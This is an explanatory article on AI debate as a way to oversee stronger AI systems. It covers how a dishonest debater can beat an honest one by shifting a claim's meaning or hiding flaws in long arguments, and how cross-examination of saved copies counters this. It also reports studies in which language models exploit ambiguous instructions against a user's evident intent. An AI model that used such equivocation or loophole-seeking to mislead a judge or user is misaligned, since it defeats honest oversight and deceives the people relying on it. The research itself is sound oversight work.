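# Ambiguous claims in AI debate: do judge and debaters need a shared reading?

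## AI debate and the places where readings of a claim can differ

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions their supervisors could not answer alone. Two AI debaters argue over a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which debater won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how to give accurate feedback to systems that outperform the people giving it.

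The usual way of training a model on human preferences requires people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. People often cannot do this for a very long proof or a large body of code, so the training may reward answers that merely look right. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's public announcement of the method, compares the debaters to expert witnesses in front of a jury. The jurors may be able to tell whose argument holds up even though they could not have done the analysis themselves.

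AI debaters argue in ordinary language, where a sentence can mean different things to different readers. So two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a sentence is true.

### How a debate runs

Under the 2018 protocol, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each debater for winning. After training, users can skip the argument and take the answer.

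Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali and takes the lead because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

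The debaters here have followed a single line of argument, without comparing the beaches or the flights. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an article that presented debate to researchers who study human judgement, explains why this might be enough. A strong debater picks the objection most likely to win, so if that objection fails, the others would probably have failed too.

AI debate rests on the hope, which Irving and colleagues state as their central claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The 2018 rules let both debaters give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters often assign the sides instead. The honest debater then defends the better answer and makes only claims it believes, while its opponent has to argue for a worse answer.

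Whether the claim holds is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies, making a careful judge better and a biased one worse, though it offers this only as an intuition.

In a 2018 experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to an image classifier, which acted as judge. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit before play began, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. When the liar could leave the digit open and count any wrong guess as a win, the honest side won 74.4%. The experiment used no language, and pixels do not have several meanings,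 so it did not test ambiguity, but it did measure how much the liar gained by keeping its claim open.

Researchers now train language models with debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems, as solver, and to criticize the solutions, as critic, with a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. Without a critic, the solver learned to convince the judge that wrong solutions were right, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and stayed near that level for much longer.

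In early runs with no word limit, though, the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. Every problem also had a reference answer, which left little room to argue over what counted as correct.

### Splitting a dispute until the judge can check it

Larger disputes need recursion, in which one disputed part of an argument is chosen as the subject of the next round. Suppose the list is 4, 7, 1, 8, 3, 6, 2, 9, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. Alice claims that the total is 42, when it is 40. The rules require her to give a total for each half of the list, and she says 20 for the first half and 22 for the second. The judge confirms that 20 and 22 make 42.

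Bob knows that the second half adds up to 20, so he challenges it. Alice has to split that half too, and claims that 3 + 6 = 9 and 2 + 9 = 13. Bob challenges the second sum. The judge adds 2 and 9, gets 11, and Alice loses.

Alice could have hidden the error somewhere else, but could not have removed it. If the total is false and the halves add up to it, at least one half is false too, so Bob can keep picking a false half until he reaches a step that the judge can check. If Alice had said 40 and split it correctly, Bob would have had no false half to pick. The number of rounds also grows slowly with the length of the list, since a million numbers need only about twenty splits. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which the debaters follow a single branch of the argument and the human judge rules only on the last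 sub-problem.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a claim that the judge would accept if most of the sound published papers on a subject supported it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so Alice must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one paper at random from Alice's two thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one that does not support the claim. Repeating this a few times will probably expose Alice's error.

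If Alice instead claims a bare majority, 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. In Li and colleagues' scheme, Bob wins outright if he shows that Alice's argument is that fragile. The scheme needs a yes or no for each paper, but two careful readers could differ over the sentence "this paper supports the claim."

### What perfect debaters could settle

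Irving and colleagues also asked which questions debate could settle in principle. They replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Computer scientists use this as a rough test of whether a computation is feasible. Given a question *q* and a transcript, H outputs yes or no.

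With no debaters, H can answer only the questions that are easy enough for H itself. Add one AI system that supplies evidence *x*, and H can settle any question for which a "yes" has a checkable proof, the class that theorists call NP. Now let a second system reply. Alice wins if there is an opening statement that survives every reply Bob could make, and further rounds extend the pattern:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

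The formula means that Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob says, Alice has a second statement such that, whatever Bob says next, and so on, H finally says yes. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this form express exactly the problems in PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer.

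One example is counting the primes with up to *n* binary digits. For *n* = 100 there are about 10³⁰ candidates, but the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single number by halving the range about a hundred times. The judge only has to add and subtract, then test that number.

Irving and colleagues are right to call these results only analogies. Optimal play assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but real debaters can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. Li and colleagues trace this problem to work from 2020, and their own protocol avoids it only for arguments that tolerate small errors. H is also idealised as a fixed program that always returns the same bit for the same string, whereas people do not always judge the same sentence the same way.

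### Ambiguous, vague and underspecified language

A reading of a statement is the set of circumstances in which a person counts it as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes several ways in which language allows different readings.

An ambiguous expression has more than one meaning. "Bat" can mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and a speaker normally intends one of the two. A vague expression has no sharp meaning. Some people are clearly bald and some clearly are not, but for others even an exact count of hairs would not settle the matter. An underspecified expression leaves out detail. "I ordered filet mignon" has a single clear meaning but leaves open whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. The customer will still be annoyed if a waiter brings it raw, but not if a butcher does.

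These cases also need different fixes. Someone who says "bat" can explain which one they meant. "Bald" may have no hidden cut-off, so the parties would have to invent one. Understanding the filet example requires a fact about the customer that the sentence doesn't contain.

For debate, a more useful working definition is broader and counts a claim as ambiguous if it has at least two reasonable readings, one of which can be true while the other is false. A vague claim can qualify, because two judges may disagree about where a vague term stops applying. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, notes that we have to look to logic and mathematics to find precise terms, which helps explain why sums and primes are convenient examples of debate.

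### Where readings can part

In a debate, the judge and debaters can differ in how they read the question, a claim that a debater makes, or the standard the judge uses to decide.

Even in the vacation example, the question can be read in more than one way. In the 2018 paper, the traveller asks "Where should I go on vacation?", while OpenAI's announcement words it as "What's the best place to go on vacation?" A late passport counts against Bali under the first wording but arguably not under the second, since one traveller's missing document doesn't make Bali a worse place. Neither version gives a budget or a date, so the right answer depends on details the asker left out.

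Bob's claim about the passport can also be read in two ways. "Expedited service takes two weeks" could mean two weeks from posting the form to receiving the passport, or two weeks of processing plus time in the post. If the flight leaves in sixteen days, the choice of reading may decide the debate. Bob can also benefit from leaving the meaning unclear, by defending the claim on one reading and drawing a conclusion from the other, which is called equivocation.

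The judge's standard is easier to overlook, because it appears once in the rules and the debaters may never mention it again. "Most useful true thing" combines two tests, usefulness and truth, which can favor different debaters, as when one says something true but dull and the other says something helpful but slightly exaggerated. Later work often uses a narrower standard. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the judge tries to identify the debater defending the correct answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge assesses whether a stronger model's answer is correct.

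Even the word "correct" needs to be defined. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge rules on the final answer and not on the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning should win. A critic who thought the job was to find bad reasoning would lose that round despite being right about the reasoning.

Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, because otherwise a short debate cannot substitute for a long one. But they suspect that human judges will find this rule unnatural and keep believing the opponent's more convincing points. Two judges could therefore agree on what every sentence in a transcript means and still name different winners. Li and colleagues partly solve this problem by having all parties agree, before the debate starts, on the rule that turns answers about sub-claims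 into an answer about the main claim.

### Sharing a reading or predicting one

A difference in reading matters because it changes what the judge ends up believing. A person's prior probability for something is the probability they give it before receiving a piece of information, and their posterior probability is the one they give it after taking that information into account. A judge who is undecided between Alaska and Bali at first has a prior of 50% for each. If Bob's passport reply raises Bali to 80%, that is the judge's posterior for Bali. How much the probability changes depends on what the judge took Bob to mean.

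Halpern and Kets (2012), in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, study the general form of this situation, in which everyone hears the same announcement but each listener may take it to report a different event. In one of their examples, a politician makes an ambiguous statement, knowing that different groups of voters will take it differently and that each group will think its own reading is the only one. The politician only needs to predict the voters' readings, without sharing all of them.

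A debater is in a similar position, since its reward depends on the judge's verdict. So the central question is whether everyone involved must read a claim the same way, or only be able to predict how the judge will read it. Prediction is the weaker requirement. An honest debater could use it to attack a false claim in the sense the judge has given it, and to avoid phrases the judge is likely to misunderstand. But a dishonest debater could also use it to find phrases that mislead.

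Predicting the judge's reading also doesn't help an asker who meant something else. If the judge takes "best place" to mean the best beaches, two debaters who predict this will argue about beaches, even if the traveller wanted mountains. And prediction works only if the judge keeps the same reading throughout. Suppose the judge takes "two weeks" one way when Bob says it and another way when deciding whether the traveller can catch the flight. The judge then accepts both halves of Bob's argument but never holds a reading on which both are true.

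## How a debater wins by shifting the meaning of a claim

Researchers first ran into ambiguity as a practical problem when they tried debate with people. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had humans stand in for the AI debaters (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*), and some of its members continued in 2020 with revised rules (Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*).

### The physics debates of 2019 and 2020

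The debaters argued about problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. One problem is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Both debaters understood the physics better than the judge, and one had to defend a clearly worse answer.

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to succeed more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. They wanted dishonest answers to be at a clear and systematic disadvantage, which is harder to achieve than a small edge for honesty.

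In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and they tended to rush. The team then found better judges and let them interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

The dishonest debater could often avoid the point. In a debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. After a few exchanges like this, judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

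Better reading skills might not have helped the judges. Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that a layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot tell which accusation to follow up. The debaters do know, so the rules should use their knowledge.

The team therefore introduced recursion. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four short claims, and the whole argument had to fit into 250 characters (about forty words). Each side then raised objections, which the other side could concede or challenge. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

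This made it harder to change the subject, but ambiguity became the main problem. A debater with forty words could not describe an unfamiliar concept precisely, and recursion made this worse by separating a small claim from the argument that gave it meaning. When the honest debater challenged such a claim, the dishonest debater could say it had meant whatever was most convenient at that point.

These findings are qualitative. The researchers kept changing the rules, and they give no figure for how often judges were right or how often ambiguity decided a debate. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. The debates are good evidence that a debater can beat an honest opponent by shifting the meaning of a claim, but they don't show how often this would happen.

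### One claim with two meanings

Barnes and colleagues describe the trick as an argument with two premises:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

The dishonest debater wants to establish Y, which is false, by arguing from two premises: X is true, and X implies Y. X has two reasonable readings. X1 is true but does not imply Y, while X2 implies Y but is false. If the honest debater challenges the first premise, the dishonest debater says that it meant X1, and if the honest debater challenges the second, it says that it meant X2. No single reading makes both premises true, but the debaters argue about only one of them in the last round.

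A debater can shift the meaning of a claim even in arithmetic. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that three of them are no greater than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is correct, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime in the second range is 7.

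The team saw this pattern in a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub of water, with a large air bubble inside the ice. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Here X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over."

Some made-up numbers show why this sounds convincing. Suppose the iceberg starts with 90 litres below the waterline, 60 of ice and 30 of trapped air. When the air escapes and water takes its place, the iceberg sinks until 90 litres of ice are under water. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and the iceberg's weight has hardly changed, so it still displaces 90 litres and nothing spills.

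If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement has risen from 60 to 90 litres, so X is true. But the extra 30 litres of ice only made up for the lost air, so Y does not follow. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would raise the water level, but there was no increase.

"Displacement" is also ambiguous. The displacement "due to" the ice could be the volume of ice below the waterline, or the volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside, which is larger while there is air in the submerged part. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the actual downward force, which differ very slightly because the surrounding air also helps hold the iceberg up. Any of these differences could determine whether a sentence about displacement is true.

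A judge can easily miss the switch. The judge naturally thinks of the ice alone in a round about whether the ice sinks, and of the whole object in a round about the water level. Each reading seems obvious in its own round, and the judge has little reason to compare them.

### When the meaning becomes fixed

How much the trick helps the dishonest debater depends on when they have to settle on a meaning. The following game illustrates this, though it does not come from the OpenAI work. The dishonest debater asserts "X" and "X implies Y", and the honest debater challenges one of the two. The judge rules only on the challenged premise, and always correctly for the meaning in use. The honest debater wins if that premise is false.

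| Meaning of X | Honest debater challenges "X" | Honest debater challenges "X implies Y" |
|---|---|---|
| X1: true, but does not imply Y | Honest debater loses | Honest debater wins |
| X2: implies Y, but false | Honest debater wins | Honest debater loses |

If the dishonest debater chooses the meaning after hearing the challenge, the honest debater always loses. When challenged on "X", the dishonest debater can read X as X1, and when challenged on "X implies Y", they can read X as X2.

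Now suppose the dishonest debater has to write the meaning down beforehand but can keep it secret. Let *p* be the probability that the honest debater challenges "X". The honest debater then wins with probability 1 − *p* if the meaning is X1, and with probability *p* if it is X2. Its best guarantee is a one-half chance of winning, which it gets by setting *p* to one half. The dishonest debater can prevent it from doing better by choosing X1 or X2 with equal probability.

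If the dishonest debater has to write down the meaning and show it, the honest debater always wins, because it can see which premise is false and challenge it.

With the same words, premises and judge, changing only the timing and the disclosure has taken the honest debater from certain defeat to certain victory. In this game, the debater who sees the other's strategy before responding has the advantage. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the game-theory terms "leader" for the player who commits to a strategy and "follower" for the player who sees it before responding.

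Winning half the time is still a poor result, since a judge could do as well by tossing a coin. An honest debater who could guess the secret meaning nine times out of ten would win nine times out of ten, which is about what OpenAI was aiming for. But prediction doesn't help if the opponent chooses the meaning after the challenge, because the honest debater may know exactly how its opponent will respond to either challenge and still have no winning move. So predicting a reading can replace sharing one only if the reading is fixed before the challenge.

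A real judge would have a better chance of noticing the switch than the one in the game, because the transcript includes the earlier rounds. But the OpenAI rules worked against this by having judges decide on the last round and use earlier rounds mainly as context.

### Language models and convenient readings

Some language models also choose the reading that suits their goal. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as they could while complying with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of the objects. Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked it separately what the user wanted, it always answered that the user wanted more than one.

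Another of their tests is closer to the game above. The model had to apply a tax rule of the form "A and B or C", which can be read as "(A and B) or C" or as "A and (B or C)". The researchers chose clients for whom the two readings gave different tax rates, then swapped the rates and asked again. A model that kept to one reading would do well in only one of the two cases, so a model that did well in both had changed its reading to fit the payoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B showed the strongest tendency to do this.

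Choi and colleagues gave the models the conflicting goal, so their results are better evidence of what the models can do than of what they tend to do. But debate training would create a similar incentive because it rewards debaters for winning. Some models in their tests did not take the opportunity, including several trained to reason at length. All of these models are now old.

A shift in meaning can also mislead models. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, asked models factual questions and kept only the cases where the model answered correctly and rejected a false claim made without an argument. They then presented up to three arguments for the false answer, each built around one of ten fallacies. Llama-3.1-405B avoided the false answer in about 77% of cases on average, but in only 29.4% when the fallacy was equivocation.

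Larger models were generally harder to mislead, but this pattern did not hold consistently for equivocation. On one set of questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model resisted equivocation in about 8% of cases, compared with 15% for the 8-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek-V3 resisted it in 92% of cases on the same questions.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for debate. No opponent was there to point out the switch, and the arguments also used invented facts, so the change of meaning does not fully explain the results. But invented facts could be used with the other fallacies too, so it is harder to blame them for the poor results on equivocation in particular.

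### Asking for clarification and penalising ambiguity

When X has only two possible meanings, the honest debater can ask which one its opponent means before choosing a premise to challenge. If the opponent answers honestly, or is simply held to its answer, the game becomes the version that the honest debater always wins.

But the answer also has to fit into a few dozen words, which may themselves be ambiguous. If the clarification still has two readings, and one supports each premise, the dishonest debater can still shift between them. Barnes and colleagues show how serious this problem can be with a dispute about a very long computation, in which a full description of the computer's memory at any one moment is too long for the judge to read.

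The dishonest debater gives a false final result and a rough description of the memory at the halfway point. The honest debater needs only one question at this stage. Exactly one halfway state follows from the starting point, and one would lead to the false result. These states differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater can ask about that bit and then challenge whichever half of the computation the answer makes false.

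After a couple more splits, the debaters are arguing about a stretch of the computation whose start and end are also only roughly described. A huge number of midpoints may now fit some version of the start, and a huge number may fit some version of the end, even though none fits both. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so the honest debater cannot rule them out with a feasible number of questions.

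The honest debater could instead explain the switch to the judge. In the iceberg debate, it would have to say that the opponent's original argument needed the total displacement to rise, while the opponent's defence covers only the displacement of the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that this might work sometimes but did not seem reliable. They expected it to be harder with less familiar concepts, since displacement is a fairly easy one.

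Barnes also considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might want to use. This would fix the meanings early, but Barnes told Filan it was unworkable because an opponent could take the argument in too many directions.

If a judge ruled against anyone who said something ambiguous, honest debaters could also lose, because they have the same forty words and the same difficult concepts to work with. For example, the honest debater asked a question about ice of varying density. The dishonest debater replied by asking whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, which was a fair point even though it was meant to stall. A judge who punished ambiguity might have ruled against the honest debater for asking the original question.

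The judge could try to punish only ambiguity that affects the result. But the judge would then have to know which readings make the argument fail, and the debate is supposed to reveal that. The team's solution was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved before the challenge.

### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

Another problem in the same debates, the obfuscated argument, is easy to confuse with ambiguity. This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which ones. An argument can be obfuscated even when its words keep the same meaning throughout.

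Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and offers the premises that it has none smaller than some number N and none larger than N. The honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number is not prime, so at least one premise is false. But finding out which one means learning where the factors are, which is extremely hard. The dishonest debater picks N so that both premises look equally plausible.

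Barnes and Christiano consider this a toy example that would probably not defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why a failure to find the factors proves little. Their more general strategy for defending a false claim F is harder to dismiss. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". The first premise is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because a true statement cannot imply a false one.

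This has the same form as "X" and "X implies Y", but A has only one meaning. The honest debater doesn't know whether A is true, so making the opponent define A more carefully would not help. The dishonest debater can also split each premise again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 possible end points, only one of which is false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the honest side's best response to such arguments as no better than random guessing, which here would mean a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false one.

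Barnes encountered this while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. An argument for the dishonest answer relied on Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

It is less clear how often this would happen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the OpenAI work, but Barnes more cautiously told Filan that the team had constructed several such arguments and thought they looked effective, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works.

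Distrusting all long arguments would fail for much the same reason as punishing ambiguity, since honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument and already had about thirty steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution. One debater, Alice, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the other, Bob, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim and say whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. If her argument has a flaw so well hidden that neither debater can find it, she cannot show that Bob is wrong, and Bob wins. But Alice also loses with true arguments that small changes in the probabilities would overturn.

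This scheme's guarantee depends on Bob adapting to whatever strategy Alice has chosen. Li and colleagues improve on this with a protocol in which honest play is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

Training may not produce the behavior the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play Alice and Bob on reading-comprehension questions, and the models did not learn to argue truthfully. They argue that the problem is not only model size, but models with one billion parameters are too weak to settle that.

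Bob's probabilities probably wouldn't stop a debater from shifting the meaning of a claim, either. Suppose Bob is unsure how to read "the displacement of the iceberg increases", and gives a probability of 50% both to this claim and to the claim that such an increase would make the water spill over. Alice can pick either claim, say 50% is too low, and defend the claim using the reading that makes it true.

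## Cross-examination as a way to fix a debater's meaning

In the X1/X2 game, the honest debater always wins if its opponent has to state its meaning openly before the challenge. But no debater can define every phrase in advance, so Barnes and colleagues added a rule they call cross-examination, which lets a debater later ask an earlier version of its opponent what it meant.

### Questioning a saved copy

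The system saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy that wrote any earlier claim or objection. That copy has access to the debate only up to its own statement, so it can't tell which part of the argument is under attack.

Under the OpenAI rules, a debater could show the judge a question and its answer, each up to 200 characters, in place of an argument. The debater could put the same question to about ten copies and choose which answer to show. The judge only had to read what a debater quoted. Debaters could also cross-examine an answer, which helps if the first clarification is ambiguous too.

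Copying a debater is easy if the debater is a language model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that developers can query the same model with earlier debate messages removed from its context. To recreate a copy from the middle of a debate, they would remove only the messages that came after the statement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the same idea as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false.

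In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask copies of its opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only the volume of ice. If the copies usually answer "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling, because more ice under water doesn't mean the water level rises. If they usually answer "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the opponent then switches to the other meaning, the honest debater can quote the copies' answers.

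The dishonest debater could try to avoid this by having its copies answer at random. But if each meaning comes up half the time, the chance that ten answers all use the same one is about 1 in 500, so the honest debater can almost always show the judge two answers that contradict each other.

Under this rule, a claim's meaning is set by the answers its author's saved copy would give about it. The two debaters then share a reading of the claim, but the judge may not share it. A judge who thinks "displacement" means how deep the ice sits will misunderstand the quoted answer as well as the original claim.

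### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues demonstrate the rule with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The honest debater says eight. The dishonest debater says nine, claiming that there are five primes up to 10 in addition to 11, 13, 17 and 19. The honest debater objects that there are only four primes up to 10, and the next round is about this objection.

The dishonest debater defends the five with the same two counts as before, leaving open whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. Before objecting to anything, the honest debater asks a saved copy to explain the phrase using the signs <, > and =. The answer determines where the mistake is:

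| What the copy says "between 5 and 10" means | Primes in that range | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Greater than 5 and at most 10 | 7 | There is one prime in the range, not two |
| At least 5 and at most 10 | 5 and 7 | The total counts 5 twice |

In the example, the copy chooses the first meaning. The honest debater objects that the range contains only one prime, and the judge can settle the last round by checking the numbers from 6 to 10. If the copy had chosen the second meaning, the honest debater would have accepted the count of two and objected to adding it to the other three.

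An ordinary request for clarification could have worked here, because one question is enough to settle what "between" means. A saved copy of the opponent is more useful when the honest debater notices the ambiguity only after the debate has narrowed to a single claim. By then, the opponent can choose the definition that helps its case, but a copy saved earlier has to answer without information about which definition that is.

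### A computation too long to describe

One question is not enough when a claim refers to something too large for the judge to read, as in the dispute about a very long computation. The program runs for 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ if *n* is 100. Its state is everything in its memory at a given moment. The dishonest debater gives a false final state.

If the judge could read whole states, the honest debater could find the error by repeated halving, as with the list of numbers. After *n* rounds, one step would remain.

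Now suppose the memory holds a million bits and a debater has 200 characters to describe it. At eight bits per character, there are 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible descriptions for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so each description would have to cover 2⁹⁹⁸⁴⁰⁰ states on average.

Ordinary questions stop working after the first few splits because each half of the dishonest debater's claim is defensible by itself and there are too many possible midpoints to rule out.

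Cross-examination solves this problem by letting the honest debater question a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate. The honest debater can ask for, say, bit 5,000 of the memory at step one million. The copy hasn't seen the later rounds, so its answer can't depend on which half is in dispute. A bit has only two values, so unless the copies are evenly split, they give one value more than half the time. These majority answers together specify a full state for every step, even if the dishonest debater never had such states in mind.

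The search is easier to follow with a small counter. Suppose a program starts at 0 and adds 1 eight times, so that it ends at 8. The dishonest debater says that it ends at 9 and describes every value in between as "a small number". If the honest debater asked for each bit at each step, the copies from the start would give these values:

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9

The counter jumps from 5 to 7 between steps 5 and 6. The honest debater therefore challenges the second half of the computation, then the first half of that, and after one more split only the incorrect step is left. The judge can spot the error from the last bits alone, because adding 1 to a binary number always changes its last bit, but 5 and 7 (0101 and 0111) both end in 1.

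The dishonest debater might now say that the last bit at step 6 is 0. The honest debater can again ask copies of its opponent from the start of the debate. Each copy answers 1 with probability greater than one half, so the chance that none of ten copies answers 1 is less than one in 1,000. The honest debater can then show the judge that its opponent has given two values for the same bit.

The same method works for larger programs because a single step of a computation involves only a few bits.

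### From PSPACE to NEXP

According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends what debate can settle in theory from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. Every problem in PSPACE is also in NEXP, and theorists expect NEXP to be larger.

An example is a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, with a short program that computes which points are joined. Alice claims that every point can be coloured using only three colours so that no two joined points share a colour. A complete colouring would prove this but would be far too long to write down.

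If Bob asks Alice about two joined points together, she can name two different colours whether or not three colours are enough for the whole network. Bob can instead ask one copy of Alice about the first point and another copy about the second. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so if they answer consistently, their answers define one fixed colouring of the network. If three colours are not enough, that colouring gives at least one joined pair the same colour, and Bob can ask about that pair. If the copies answer inconsistently, Bob can show that they gave the same point two colours.

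Long before AI debate, complexity theorists had shown that a weak verifier can decide every problem in NEXP by questioning two provers with unlimited computing power who can't communicate. A judge can question saved copies of a single debater in the same way, because the copies can't communicate either.

The result relies on debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to find one bad pair among 2¹⁰⁰ points, or one false step among 2¹⁰⁰, and he has to know what Alice's copies would say. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can find this out by asking, but nobody could ask about every state of a program that runs for 10³⁰ steps.

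Barnes and colleagues assume that each debater knows everything the other knows, because both are copies of the same model. One reader of their write-up doubted this, arguing that two copies working on separate puzzles would each concentrate on their own. Another replied that the debaters could share activations, the model's internal calculations, as well as weights. It is uncertain how well this would work.

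Barnes and Christiano scaled back the theoretical claim in December 2020, concluding that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could verify with that power. This shrinks the class of problems debate can decide from NEXP to MA, which contains problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a judge can check quickly using random numbers. So the NEXP result shows that cross-examination can overcome ambiguity in principle, but not that real debaters could find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed protocols for debaters with limited computing power.

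### Refusals, trick questions and unstable play

A saved copy might refuse to answer, or say that none of the suggested meanings is right. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if the evasion continued, quote the evasive answers to the judge. If a copy says that claim C is badly framed and can't be called true or false, the dishonest debater will also have trouble relying on C later.

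They call their general argument for cross-examination "hand-wavy" and think that some combination of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it. A copy can also be right to reject both meanings, and a judge who doesn't understand the subject may not be able to tell when it is.

A debater can also use cross-examination against an honest opponent. A reader of the write-up pointed out that a question could be so obscure that two honest people on the same team would answer it differently. Copies of a model might likewise disagree if asked whether "the iceberg" includes water that has seeped into cracks in the ice, simply because the debater had never considered it.

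Letting debaters choose which answer to show makes this worse. Suppose an honest debater's copies give a misleading answer 5% of the time. An opponent who asks ten copies has a 40% chance of getting at least one misleading answer to quote. Telling the judge how all ten copies answered would reduce the risk that one misleading answer sways the judge.

Training also might not settle down. Barnes and colleagues think debate with cross-examination may have no equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, but its own copies have to agree with one another. Doing both is difficult when the opponent is a copy of the same model.

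They compare this to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates can't coordinate in secret, and a team loses if its members make different choices. If both members always play rock, the other team can always play paper. If they each choose at random, their choices will differ two thirds of the time. Whatever one team does, the other has a response that wins more often than it loses, so for any pair of strategies, at least one team would want to change its own.

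This would matter less if honest debaters won every time, because they would have no reason to change their strategy and their opponents would gain nothing by changing theirs. It matters more if honesty has only a small advantage, since training might then cycle between strategies.

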